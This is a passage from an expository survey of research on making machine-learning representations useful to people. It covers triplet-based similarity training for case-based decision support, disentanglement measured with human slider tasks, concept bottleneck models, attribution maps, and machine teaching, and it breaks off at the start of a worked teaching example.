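Hilgard's and Shu's teams trained their systems on decisions that people made while looking at a particular kind of display. People can also contribute to training by judging which things look alike. These similarity judgements do not depend on a display, and people can make them without knowing anything about the subject. They are useful when a system supports a decision by showing earlier cases, such as old chest X-rays with known diagnoses beside a new one.

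### Deciding from examples

A system for *case-based decision support* stores cases with known labels, finds those closest to a new case in its representation, and shows them to the person who has to decide. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, studied this approach on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a photograph shows a butterfly or a moth. (This is not the team behind the fraction experiment.)

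They consider three ways of choosing the examples. To *justify* its prediction, a system shows the nearest case with the predicted label. In *neutral* support, it gives no prediction and shows the nearest case from each class, leaving the person to decide. In *persuasive* support, it shows the nearest case from the predicted class and the furthest case from the other class, so that the predicted class looks like the obvious match.

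All three depend on what "nearest" means. An ordinary classifier learns by minimising cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. This loss falls as moths and butterflies move to opposite sides of the representation space, but it hardly depends on which moths are next to each other. Two photographs may be neighbours because of a pattern people cannot see. A person then learns little about the first photograph from the second, even if the classifier labels both correctly.

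A separate model, trained only on people's judgements of similarity, could accompany the classifier's prediction with examples that look more like the case being classified. Liu and colleagues reject this because the examples would come from a different representation than the prediction, which they call persuasion rather than justification. They want a single representation that separates the classes and also places cases close together when people see them as similar.

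### Adding a loss for similarity

The additional training data are triplet judgements. A person sees a reference image above two candidates and picks the one that looks more like the reference. For butterflies and moths, 80 online workers each answered 50 questions about a set of 200 photographs, which gave 4,000 triplets. For chest X-rays, which are harder to compare, 100 workers each answered 20 questions.

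Let xʳ be the reference, x⁺ the candidate that the person chose, x⁻ the other candidate, and d the distance between two images in the representation. Training minimises

λ · Σ [−log p(y|x)] + (1 − λ) · Σ max(d(xʳ, x⁺) − d(xʳ, x⁻) + 1, 0).

The first sum is the cross-entropy over labelled images. The second is the *triplet margin loss* over the human judgements, and λ sets the balance between them. Setting λ = 1 gives an ordinary classifier, and λ = 0 gives a model of similarity that cannot classify. Liu and colleagues used λ = 0.5 and found in simulations that 0.2 and 0.8 gave similar results.

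Suppose the representation has only two numbers, with the reference at (0, 0), the candidate that people chose as more similar at (1.2, 1.6) and the other at (1.5, 0). The chosen candidate is at a distance of 2 and the other at 1.5, so the order is wrong, and the triplet loss is 2 − 1.5 + 1 = 1.5. Training then moves the chosen candidate to a distance of 1.5 and the other to 2. The order is now correct, but the loss is still 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5, because it reaches zero only when the other candidate is at least 1 further away than the chosen one. If the model gives the reference's correct label a probability of 0.8 throughout, the cross-entropy is 0.22, and the combined loss with λ = 0.5 falls from 0.86 to 0.36.

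### Triplets that contradict the labels

People sometimes judge that a moth looks more like a certain butterfly than like another moth. The triplet loss then pulls the moth towards the butterfly while cross-entropy pushes the two apart. Liu and colleagues therefore tried removing every triplet in which the person had judged an image from a different class to be more similar than one from the same class. This removed about 16% of the triplets for butterflies and moths and 21% for X-rays. A model trained on the remaining triplets is worse at predicting similarity judgements in general. For butterflies and moths, the version with 50 numbers per image predicted 70.7% of new judgements with filtering and 76.2% without it.

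The argument for filtering comes from a simulation with drawings of fictional insects. Head and body size determine an insect's class, while tail length and texture are irrelevant. A simulated person compares insects by a weighted distance over these four features and always picks the class of the more similar example. In the setting below, this person gives almost no weight to one of the two useful features, but would still be right 92% of the time by comparing each insect with all the labelled ones.

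| Training data for the representation | Simulated person's accuracy with neutral support |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 89.7% |
| Labels and all triplets | 88.0% |
| Labels and filtered triplets | 94.9% |
| Labels and triplets whose two candidates share a class | 96.0% |
| Labels and triplets derived from the labels | 72.3% |

Without filtering, the triplets did not help at all. But the filter uses the labels, so it might simply be giving the model the labels a second time. The last two rows address this possibility. For one, the team derived triplets from the labels without consulting the simulated person, treating any insect as more similar to one of its own class than to one of the other. Support based on the resulting representation was much worse than with labels only. The other row uses triplets in which both candidates belong to the same class, so the choice between them cannot reveal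 the label. These triplets worked as well as the filtered ones.

The team suggests that label-derived triplets cause overfitting. These triplets may also erase the differences within each class, since a model can satisfy them all by squeezing each class into a small region, which makes the choice of nearest example almost arbitrary. Under either explanation, the simulation supports the claim that the benefit came from information about which examples look alike. The team did not repeat this control with real people.

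### What people did with the examples

In the experiments with people, participants saw a test image and one labelled example from each of two classes, then chose between the classes without seeing the classifier's prediction. One group saw randomly chosen examples. The test set for butterflies and moths had 40 photographs, and each group had 30 people. The participants who judged X-rays had no medical training but first read basic instructions about where the lungs and heart are.

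| Examples in view | Butterfly or moth | Normal or pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, ordinary classifier's representation | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Random example from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Neutral, human-compatible representation | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Persuasive, ordinary classifier's representation | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Persuasive, human-compatible representation | 97.8% | 90.0% |
| Ordinary classifier alone | 97.5% | 97.3% |

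Examples chosen using a classifier that made almost no mistakes were worse than random ones for butterflies and moths, and no better than random for X-rays. The human-compatible representation classified the images about as accurately, but its examples raised people's accuracy above what they achieved with the ordinary classifier's examples, by 35 percentage points for butterflies and moths and 15 for X-rays. This is strong evidence that a model's accuracy does not determine how useful its examples are to people.

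This result is weaker evidence about how large the benefit would be elsewhere. The differences are far too large to be chance variation among participants, but everyone in a group saw the same 40 photographs with the same examples. The 35-point gap is about 14 photographs, and a different test set or a retrained network might give a different figure. The two representations for butterflies and moths also differed in size (50 numbers and 512), because the team chose the version of each that did best in preliminary tests.

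Nobody judged the images without examples, so the experiments do not show how much having examples helped. The instructions, documented in Liu's doctoral dissertation, *Empowering Humans with Machines* (2024), also told participants to classify each image by deciding which example looked more like it. Participants were therefore supposed to rely only on what they saw, not on any knowledge they had of moths. A radiologist would probably treat the examples as one source of evidence among several, so the effect of examples on a radiologist's accuracy could be quite different.

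### Why did people barely prefer the new neighbours?

A separate experiment tested whether people see the new representation's examples as more similar to the test image. Thirty people saw each butterfly or moth with two examples, one from each representation, and said which looked more similar. They chose the new representation's example 53% of the time (p = 0.04). For X-rays the figure was 52%, which was not significantly different from chance. These preferences are tiny compared with the differences in accuracy.

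This is partly because the two tasks involve different comparisons. In the direct comparison, both examples come from the class the classifier predicted. In neutral support, people compare an example from the right class with one from the wrong class. Suppose the right-class example is at a perceived distance of 3 from the test image under both representations, but the wrong-class example is at 4 under the first and 2.5 under the second. The person then answers correctly with the first representation and incorrectly with the second. A direct comparison of the right-class examples would show no difference.

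The wrong-class examples could therefore explain the gap, but evidence in the appendix suggests they don't. It comes from a simulated viewer of the butterflies and moths, a model trained only on triplet judgements. The simulated viewer rated the new representation's example as more similar to the test image in 70% of cases for right-class examples and 97.5% for wrong-class examples. A wrong-class example that looks more like the test image should make the decision harder. The simulated viewer was right 87.5% of the time with either representation, whereas real people scored 95.3% with the new one and 60.5% with the other.

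The simulated viewer is evidently a poor substitute for people on this question. It correctly predicted only about 76% of people's judgements on new triplets, where guessing would give 50%. The candidates in its training triplets were also sampled from the whole training set, whereas a support system retrieves close neighbours. People may have seen confusing similarities in the ordinary classifier's wrong-class examples that the simulation missed.

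The 53% is an average, and preferences may also have varied widely between photographs. People could have strongly preferred the new example for the 14 or so photographs that account for the gap, and the old example for many of the others, where either was good enough for people to answer correctly. The team could test both explanations by having people compare the wrong-class examples too, and by reporting the preferences for each photograph.

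For X-rays, Liu and colleagues suggest that laypeople struggle to see differences between two images of the same class. But the new representation may not match people's sense of similarity on X-rays any better than the old one. In an appendix table, the ordinary classifier's 512-number representation predicted 58.8% of new similarity judgements, and the new one predicted 60.2%, or 56.1% with filtering. (The accompanying text instead gives 72.2% for the new one.) If the table is right, the 15-point gain in accuracy may come from some other effect of the triplets on how the images are arranged. Training a representation on label-derived triplets for X-rays and testing it with people would help to settle this.

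### Neutral and persuasive examples

Persuasive examples gave the highest accuracy in both tasks, but Liu and colleagues do not recommend them. They say these examples push people to follow the predicted label, probably cause over-reliance and may be unethical in practice. The researchers used persuasive examples only as a further measure of how well a representation matches human perception. They argue that decision support should do more than maximise accuracy, since a designer could do that by manipulating people with misleadingly distant examples. Neutral selection preserves people's agency because it treats both classes alike.

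In the simulation with fictional insects, one simulated person looked only at tail length and texture, which have nothing to do with the class. With neutral examples from the human-compatible representation, this person was right 76% of the time, about the same as with neutral examples from the ordinary classifier's representation. With persuasive examples, this person was right 100% of the time. The simulated person couldn't see any relevant feature, so the 100% accuracy came entirely from the classifier's prediction, which was used to choose the examples. Real people were 97.8% accurate on butterflies and moths, which is also almost exactly what they would have scored by copying the classifier.

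When the prediction is wrong, persuasive selection shows the nearest example from the wrong class and the furthest example from the right class, so it leads people into the error. A classifier that is 97.5% accurate on 40 photographs makes only one mistake, too few to measure how people respond to mistakes.

Neutral selection has weaknesses too. If a case lies close to the boundary between the classes, both examples may look so much like it that people cannot choose between them. Two close neighbours also show little of the variety within each class. The similarity judgements come from a particular group of people looking at a particular set of images, and Liu and colleagues warn that judgements about X-rays from patients of one sex or race might not generalise to others.

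Close neighbours are not always the best examples. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) asked 98 people to judge whether a network had correctly read handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script unfamiliar to them. The network had misread half of the 36 digits. Participants saw each digit with three examples from the class the network had predicted. One group saw the digit's nearest neighbours, and the other saw typical members of the class, which were on average about 40% further from the digit.

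People who saw typical examples rated wrong predictions as less correct than people who saw the nearest examples did (2.49 against 2.83 on a five-point scale). Both groups rated correct predictions about equally (4.33 and 4.35). The nearest examples from the wrong class resemble the misread digit, so the mistake looks reasonable, while typical examples reveal the mismatch. The effect is modest, but it matters for systems that justify a prediction by its nearest case, because choosing neighbours that look more similar to people could make errors harder to spot.

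### From supporting a person to teaching one

Liu and colleagues measured accuracy only while participants could see the examples, which stayed in view for every test image. They did not test anyone without the examples before or afterwards. Participants who judged butterflies and moths saw up to 80 labelled examples in about four minutes, so some may have learned to tell the two apart. The consent form listed learning to recognise species as a possible benefit. In a later chapter of his dissertation, Liu studies how to teach people with concepts and examples, but he tests the method only on simulated learners.

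A learner who sees only a few labelled examples infers the other labels by similarity. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the teacher and learner judge similarity differently. The learner has to sort a grid of items into categories. The teacher is a computer program that knows the categories and reveals the label of one item from each. *Representational alignment* is the degree to which the teacher's arrangement of the items on the grid matches the learner's.

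The teacher finds the centre of each category on its own grid and reveals the label of an item near it. If the teacher's grid matches the learner's, that item is also near the centre of the category for the learner. If someone has shuffled the teacher's grid, the item may be at the edge of the category on the learner's grid. A learner who gives every item the label of its nearest labelled neighbour will then mislabel many items, even though the teacher's labels are all correct.

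The experiment had 480 participants in 24 groups of 20. The groups differed in the degree of alignment (six levels), in whether the items were blank cells or stick-figure dinosaurs, and in whether the categories filled quadrants or columns of the grid. Accuracy generally rose with alignment. For categories in columns, the correlation between alignment and average accuracy was 0.86 with dinosaurs (p = 0.03) and 0.59 with blank cells (p = 0.22). Each correlation is based on only six group averages. Several participants ignored nearness and labelled the grid in tile-like patterns, so a teacher that assumes nearest-neighbour learners will sometimes be wrong about real people.

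Sucholutsky and colleagues also report that a well-aligned teacher who makes many mistakes can be as good as an accurate but badly aligned one. They tested this by simulating the teacher's errors. No participant saw a wrong label, and the team later changed the answer key and scored the same answers again. In this simulation, a teacher with no errors and an alignment of 0.3 led to about the same accuracy as one with a 40% error rate and an alignment of 0.8. Real learners might notice that a label looks out of place and stop trusting the teacher, or they might build their whole answer around it. The human evidence therefore supports only the benefit of alignment.

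This experiment also measured aided accuracy, because the revealed labels stayed on the screen while participants sorted the rest. It shows that alignment affects how well people generalise from a few examples in front of them, but it doesn't show whether they remember the categories afterwards. Separate research studies how to choose sequences of examples that teach a category, and tests learners without aids.

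In another simulation, a teacher chose the same examples for a whole class of learners with different arrangements. Average accuracy fell quickly as the class grew, then levelled off. Liu and colleagues pooled the judgements of 80 or 100 people into one representation and used it to choose examples for others. This worked for butterflies and moths, where people presumably see much the same similarities, but a shared representation may work less well where they differ.

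### Vision models that match human similarity

Much larger projects have since aligned vision models with human similarity judgements. They measure success mainly by agreement with those judgements or by performance on machine tasks. None of the results described here shows whether people make better decisions when an aligned model helps them.

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) addresses the cost of collecting enough judgements. The team started with an existing set of odd-one-out judgements, in which people see three images and pick the one that fits least. They adjusted a large vision model's representation until it predicted 61.7% of these choices. Guessing would give 33%, and disagreement among people limits the best possible score to about 67%. They then used this model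 to generate artificial judgements for a much larger collection of photographs, and trained other vision models on those judgements.

The largest improvement was in comparisons between broad categories. One of the original models placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because they shared textures, colours or backgrounds. After training, it placed lizards closer to other animals. On new odd-one-out questions about broad categories, the original models gave the majority's answer 36% to 57% of the time, and the aligned models gave it 66% to 69% of the time. The aligned models were also more uncertain on questions that people took longer to answer. In 32 of 40 tests, they were better than the original models at classifying images from a single labelled example per class.

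Agreement on fine distinctions within a category rose less, from 46–63% to 59–63%. Telling a normal X-ray from one with pneumonia is such a distinction, so the larger gains on broad categories may not carry over to medical examples. Similarly, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) links individual features of a model's representation that people can understand to agreement with human judgements about broad categories, but not about fine visual detail.

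Some of the newest work no longer assumes that everyone judges similarity the same way. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) fine-tunes models that predict a person's brain activity from an image. Agreement with a person's own similarity judgements rose by an average of 190% after training on that individual and 119% after training on a population. The models' predictions of brain activity became 9% and 7% less accurate, respectively, a trade-off like the one that λ controls. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) applies a triplet loss to short videos of people and tests the resulting model on similarity judgements about 50 videos not used in training.

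The same person can also judge similarity differently in different settings. In the 1970s the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that similarity cannot be a distance, because people's judgements depend on context and on which item they start from. Robert Nosofsky later showed that distances fit human judgements well if the weight of each dimension may change with the context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) builds on this idea by collecting odd-one-out judgements relative to a context image. The representation used to choose the butterflies and X-rays has one fixed distance for every comparison, so it would give the same neighbours to a doctor looking for pneumonia and a doctor checking for a broken rib, although they should be looking for different similarities.

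## Testing whether people can grasp latent dimensions and concepts

Triplet judgements constrain only the distances between whole images, so a representation can match people's sense of similarity even if none of its individual numbers means anything to them. Other researchers have tried to make the numbers meaningful, either by training a model so that each one controls a single visible property or by fixing in advance what each one stands for. People can then try to control the model through these numbers, predict its answers from them, or use them to make decisions.

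### Latent dimensions and disentanglement

A *generative model* g turns a short list of numbers z into an instance x = g(z), such as an image. Each number in z is a *latent dimension*. In a model that draws white shapes on a black background, one latent dimension might control a shape's size and another its horizontal position. An *autoencoder* learns g together with an encoder that compresses each image into z. Its loss measures only how well g reconstructs the image, so training does not favor representations in which each dimension controls one property.

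In a *disentangled* representation, each latent dimension corresponds to one of the factors that generated the data. Suppose the slider for one dimension moves a shape left and right, and the slider for another moves it up and down. If we rotate these two dimensions by 45 degrees, each slider moves the shape diagonally, and the representation is entangled.

Researchers have several automatic scores for this. The *mutual information gap* (MIG) finds, for each true factor v, the latent dimension with the most information about v and the one with the second most. It is the average over all factors of

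[I(z₁; v) − I(z₂; v)] / H(v),

where z₁ and z₂ are those two dimensions, I is mutual information and H(v) is the entropy of the factor. With diagonal sliders, both dimensions contain equal information about horizontal position, so the gap for that factor is zero. The DCI disentanglement score instead measures whether each latent dimension is useful for predicting only one factor. Both scores reach 1 for perfect disentanglement, and both require knowledge of the true factors, which researchers usually have only for artificial data.

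### Reproducing a target with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested whether people find disentangled models easier to understand. Each participant sees an image x = g(z) beside a target x′ = g(z′) and adjusts it with sliders, one for each latent dimension. The image changes immediately. Participants try to make the two images agree on 90% of their active pixels, or 75% for handwritten digits, and may skip a question after 30 to 45 seconds of active effort. The team expected people who understood the sliders to move each one directly to the right place, and everyone else to search by trial and error.

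The team used two artificial datasets. dSprites contains simple shapes that vary in five factors (type, size, rotation, and x and y position). Sinelines, which the team created, contains curves that add a straight line to a sine wave and also vary in five factors. For each dataset, the team compared an autoencoder, a variational autoencoder (VAE) and a "ground-truth" model whose sliders were the true factors. A VAE adds a penalty that keeps the distribution of z close to a simple fixed one, and is reputed to produce more interpretable dimensions. Fifteen online workers per dataset tried five targets with each of the three models.

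| Dataset and model | DCI | MIG | Targets reproduced | Rated difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites, VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines, autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines, VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

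Ranking the models by the share of targets that people reproduced gave the same order as both automatic scores. The difference between the autoencoder and the ground-truth model remained significant after a strict correction for the study's 435 statistical tests.

The agreement is less close in the details. The two VAEs had the same DCI score, but people found the one for dSprites much harder. While working on a target, they also accumulated slightly more error on average with the dSprites VAE than with the autoencoder. A participant who thought aloud found that two of the dSprites VAE's sliders moved the shape diagonally, whereas on Sinelines one slider changed the slope and another the height. A score averaged over all dimensions can hide such differences. Comparing three models per dataset, one of them perfect by construction, is also an easy test of a score. The results support using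 these scores to tell very entangled models from very disentangled ones, but not to choose between two models in the middle.

### Why the task matters

Ross and colleagues compared the sliders with a more conventional test, in which 60 other workers guessed whether a hidden dimension was low, medium or high with the help of other images in which that dimension varied. This test did not reliably separate the models. In one version, people were right 81% of the time with the Sinelines autoencoder and 65% with the ground-truth model, the opposite of the expected order. Participants who thought aloud said they had just matched pictures. The autoencoder's examples were sometimes so alike that matching was trivial, while in the ground-truth model a rotation near zero looked almost the same as one near a full turn. Buçinca and colleagues had found a similar gap between tasks that require people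 to study a display and tasks in which they can ignore it.

The third dataset was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with no known generating factors. Each of 105 workers used one model. When the models had five or fewer continuous dimensions, people reproduced 38% of targets with the autoencoder, 40% with the VAE, 51% with InfoGAN (a model that learns to separate a digit's identity from its style) and 62% with a β-TCVAE, which penalises statistical dependence between dimensions. They reproduced 73% with a version of the β-TCVAE that had also learned from digit labels. DCI and MIG cannot be computed without known generating factors, so the results can be compared only with the order that researchers expected, which they match.

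The best model gave people a separate control for choosing the digit, which was an unusual advantage. All ten students who thought aloud while using the model commented on this control. The model may therefore have done better than the others more because this one control had an obvious meaning than because its dimensions were better disentangled in general.

On MNIST, the team excluded anyone who had reproduced none of the seven targets. With ten dimensions, this left 42% of participants for the autoencoder and 88% for the model trained with labels, with completion rates of 35% and 71%. If everyone excluded had failed every question, the rates for all participants would be about 15% and 62%. The exclusions therefore made the gap look smaller, whereas those in the fraction experiment by Liu, Christian and colleagues exaggerated the gap in that experiment.

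People might also do better with a less expressive model because it can draw fewer images, so they have fewer to search through. Ross and colleagues argue that this cannot be the main explanation, because people did best with the Sinelines ground-truth model, which can draw every curve in the dataset exactly. Different students also gave similar names, such as "rotation" and "thickness", to several sliders of the model trained with labels. Most could not name any of the autoencoder's sliders, and they moved one at a time until the agreement figure stopped rising. One said this took so little thought that they could have held a conversation while doing it.

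People's performance improved most consistently from question to question with the ground-truth models and the model trained with labels, so they were probably learning how the sliders worked. The experiment gives good evidence that people came to understand some models better than others. It was not designed to test whether they learned anything about the data, and they already knew how to recognise a 7 and a sine wave.

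### Rearranging the representation during training

*Human in the Latent Loop* (HILL; Geissler, Krupp and colleagues, 2025) lets people change the model, which stays fixed in the slider task. The tool projects a classifier's representation onto a two-dimensional scatterplot, with colours for the classes and black borders around the classifier's mistakes. Users can drag single points or whole clusters. An added loss term then pulls the model towards the centres, spread and separation of the classes in the user's arrangement, while the usual cross-entropy term still rewards correct classification.

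Fourteen people used the tool on two classifiers, one for small photographs and one for human activities recorded by wearable sensors. They rearranged each plot at four points during training. The highest reported accuracies were 87.3% for photographs and 75% for activities, each about 2 percentage points above ordinary training. Geissler and colleagues report that even the worst participants' models could outperform the baseline.

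This consistency makes it doubtful that human intuition caused the gain. Some participants pulled similar classes apart, others pushed them together, and a few reversed their strategy halfway through. If nearly all these arrangements helped, any additional pressure towards compact clusters may have been enough. Comparing the participants with a program that tightened the clusters automatically would test this. Participants also saw the validation accuracy after each round and could adjust their strategy to it, and the paper reports its results on the same validation data.

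The users controlled the model to some extent, but nobody tested whether they became better at recognising photographs or activities. Their ratings of how well they understood the plot varied with their success. This is a reason to distrust such ratings, since success may have made people feel they understood.

### Fixing the meaning of each number in advance

The dimensions of a *concept bottleneck model*, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, are named concepts, such as "striped chest" or "white throat", so people don't have to discover what they mean. A concept encoder g turns an image x into a value between 0 and 1 for each concept. A second part, f, predicts the class y from these values alone, so y = f(g(x)). Training usually requires images that people have labelled with both the class and the concepts. This g maps images to numbers, the reverse of a generative model's g.

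A user who sees that the encoder has missed a striped chest can correct that value and let f compute a new answer. Researchers call this correction an *intervention*. Suppose f computes a score s = 2 × (striped chest) − 1 and converts it to the probability of a species with 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Changing the concept from 0 to 1 then raises the probability from 27% to 73%.

The bottleneck in the original bird model had 112 concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how many concepts people can handle. They recruited 125 online workers and gave some of them explanations that added up weighted concepts, much as a simple f does. These participants looked at photographs of scenes and ticked the concepts they could see, while the screen updated the scores of four possible classes. Another group saw ten example images for each class.

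| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | not applicable | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the three concept groups, the last column gives the accuracy of the class that the computer scored highest from a participant's ticks. The team used only photographs for which correct ticks would give the model's answer, so perfect recognition would have produced 100%. The shortfall of about 35 points therefore comes entirely from concepts that participants overlooked or ticked wrongly. With roughly 30 people per group, the standard error of the difference between the 8-concept group and the example-image group is about 7 points, so the 4.8-point difference is not evidence that concepts help.

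Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, mainly because 82% of participants preferred 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% preferred 64. Participants could not choose a number between 32 and 64, and recognition had already fallen at 16 concepts. It is therefore better to read 32 as the most concepts that many people will tolerate than as the most they can use well.

They also found that concepts are often harder for a model to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. For example, every concept used to explain "bathroom", including toilet and shower, was harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. A familiar concept name can therefore give a false impression of how the model reached its answer. The explanation also depends on which collection of labelled images is used. With one collection, the explanation for "hockey arena" included an ice rink and a goal, and with another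 it consisted of "plaything" and "road".

### Predicting the model on new images

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) removed the explanations before testing people. They studied *attribution maps* rather than concepts. These maps highlight the regions of an image that influenced a classifier. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the classifier's answers and, in some groups, attribution maps. They then predicted the classifier's answers to seven new images without maps, though they could look back at earlier examples. The study had 1,150 participants, and each analysis included about 240 people in eight groups.

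The measure of usefulness is the ratio

Utility = P(prediction matches the model, after training with maps) / P(prediction matches the model, after training without maps).

A value above 1 means that the maps helped. The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. By the third round, people who had trained without maps correctly predicted 62.9% of its answers, while those who had seen Grad-CAM, one of six kinds of map, correctly predicted 84.1%. A control group saw maps that marked eye-catching regions but were unrelated to the classifier. This group did no better than the group without maps, so Grad-CAM's advantage cannot come just from having something extra to look at.

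The second classifier sorted leaves into two botanical families, and three kinds of map helped significantly. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and no map helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows where to look but not what to look for. For example, a map can show that a classifier uses the ears without showing whether their width or shape matters. Maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which fits this explanation. But the experiment covered only three classification problems, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. Named concepts might supply the missing information, but this experiment did not test them.

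The classifier got half of the husky and wolf images wrong, so someone who predicted its answers perfectly and gave them as their own would name the right animal only half the time. Understanding a model improves judgement about the world only if the model captures something true that the person does not already know, as may be true of concept vectors from a chess-playing network. The leaf images are more promising, because most people cannot tell the two families apart. The best group predicted 86.3% of the classifier's answers in the last round, compared with 78.6% without maps. If the classifier was accurate, these people probably also learned something about leaves, but Colin and colleagues compared their answers only with the classifier's.

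### Features from sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* re-encodes a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept, which they can then name. They don't have to choose the concepts in advance, but they still have to check that people understand the features.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people tried to predict how strongly two features would activate on images. For each feature, they saw five images that strongly activated it, with scores for each region, and described what it seemed to detect. They then estimated its activation on other images. The features, one for leafless branches and one for water, were among the most strongly active, so they may be easier to understand than typical ones. The analysis also excluded people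 whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, which removed some who had not understood them. Predicting a feature's response to water is also a smaller achievement than predicting the model's final answer.

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students rated how interpretable they found features and single neurons, but they did not predict the model's behaviour, control it or make decisions with it. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants spent 30 minutes of a two-hour session exploring a classifier of news articles, looking for features that accompanied particular answers or mistakes. Finding such features could help an engineer diagnose the classifier, but participants were not trying to get better at sorting the articles themselves.

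### Deciding with a concept bottleneck

Experiments on concept bottlenecks have gone further and measured decisions. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) analysed results from 705 people across two studies in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*. In one, participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they distinguished two species of sparrow by visible features. Each model used six concepts and was right on eight of the ten items each person saw.

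| Support in view | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

People with concepts did significantly better than people with no support, and slightly better than the models' 80%. But in both studies, they did not do significantly better overall than people who saw only the predicted label. Concepts did help with emails the model had misclassified, where people were right 68% of the time with fixed concepts and 55% with the label alone (p = 0.047).

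Bogani and colleagues also report an advantage for people who edited the concepts. About a third of those who could edit them never did. Excluding these people raises the group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly above the 79% with labels alone (p = 0.049). This comparison loses the benefit of random assignment, since people who bother to edit concepts may also look more carefully at the birds. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but think it is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the same exclusion made no difference for emails. That argument is weak, as careful inspection may help more with plumage than with the tone of an email. Participants did edit sensibly, changing 33% of the wrong concept values for sparrows but only 5% of the right ones.

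Correcting a model's concept values does not necessarily improve its answer. When Koh and colleagues introduced these models, they had a program replace wrong concept values with the true ones, and the models became more accurate. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, let people make the changes. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin lesions with the help of a model. Their changes often made the concept values more accurate and generally did not make them less so, but the model's diagnoses mostly did not improve. Only 14 of 93 interventions changed the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model and the doctors gave weight to different concepts.

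They also had 104 people play the card game Blackjack with advice from a model. Players agreed with the model on 87% of the moves where they had changed a concept and 77% of the others, but changing concepts did not significantly raise the accuracy of their play. Players who saw the concepts but could not edit them did slightly better than those who got only advice (p = 0.042 on a one-sided test). The groups had only 13 players each, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from changing concepts. Everyone played their first game without the model and the other fourteen with it, so there was no later unaided game to compare with the first.

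Bogani and colleagues did not test how people performed without the model afterwards either, and they withheld the correct answers partly to limit learning during the task. They describe an earlier experiment, by Das and colleagues in 2023, that did measure unaided performance. Participants played a game alone, then with concept-based explanations, then alone again, and the explanations improved their unaided play in two games. Each condition had only 15 people, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Both games required a sequence of moves, so the result may not carry over to classification tasks such as telling sparrows apart.

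## Teaching people to recognise visual categories

Bogani, Furby and their colleagues measured people's decisions while a model was helping them. Researchers in *machine teaching* usually test people after the help has ended, because the aim is for people to manage without it. The teacher is a program that already has the correct rule for sorting the images and chooses the examples that should help a learner pick up that rule fastest. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) explains that people need these examples, even though the rule is already known, because a program can't copy its parameters into a person as it can into another program.

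To choose good examples, the program needs a model of how people learn. In *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014) proposed a model that later experiments with explanations also use. They wanted to train online workers who label photographs, for instance to help bird surveys.

### A learner who switches between rules

In this model, a learner always has one rule, or hypothesis, in mind, such as "the colourful ones are butterflies". Each hypothesis h gives an image x a score h(x), which is positive for a butterfly and negative for a moth. The further the score is from zero, the more confident the answer. At the start, the learner picks a hypothesis at random from a prior distribution P₀. The teacher then shows an image, the learner guesses, and the teacher reveals the true label y, which is +1 for a butterfly and −1 for a moth. A learner who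 was right keeps the same hypothesis. A learner who was wrong picks again at random, with probabilities

P(h) ∝ P₀(h) × ∏ 1 / (1 + exp(−α h(x) y)),

where the product covers only the images so far that h gets wrong. A confident mistake costs a hypothesis most of its weight, while a narrow one costs about half. The number α sets how strongly learners react to mistakes. If α is infinite, a single mistake eliminates a hypothesis for good, as earlier theories of teaching assumed.

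Each hypothesis has an error rate err(h), the share of the teaching images it gets wrong. The learner's expected error is the average of these rates, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis. Finding the smallest set of images that brings this below a target is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact method is known. Singla and colleagues' algorithm, STRICT, instead adds one image at a time. Let Q(h) be the weight of h before we rescale the weights to add up to 1. STRICT picks the image that maximises

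Σ [Q(h) before the image − Q(h) after it] × err(h),

which favours images that take a lot of weight away from bad hypotheses.

### One step with three hypotheses

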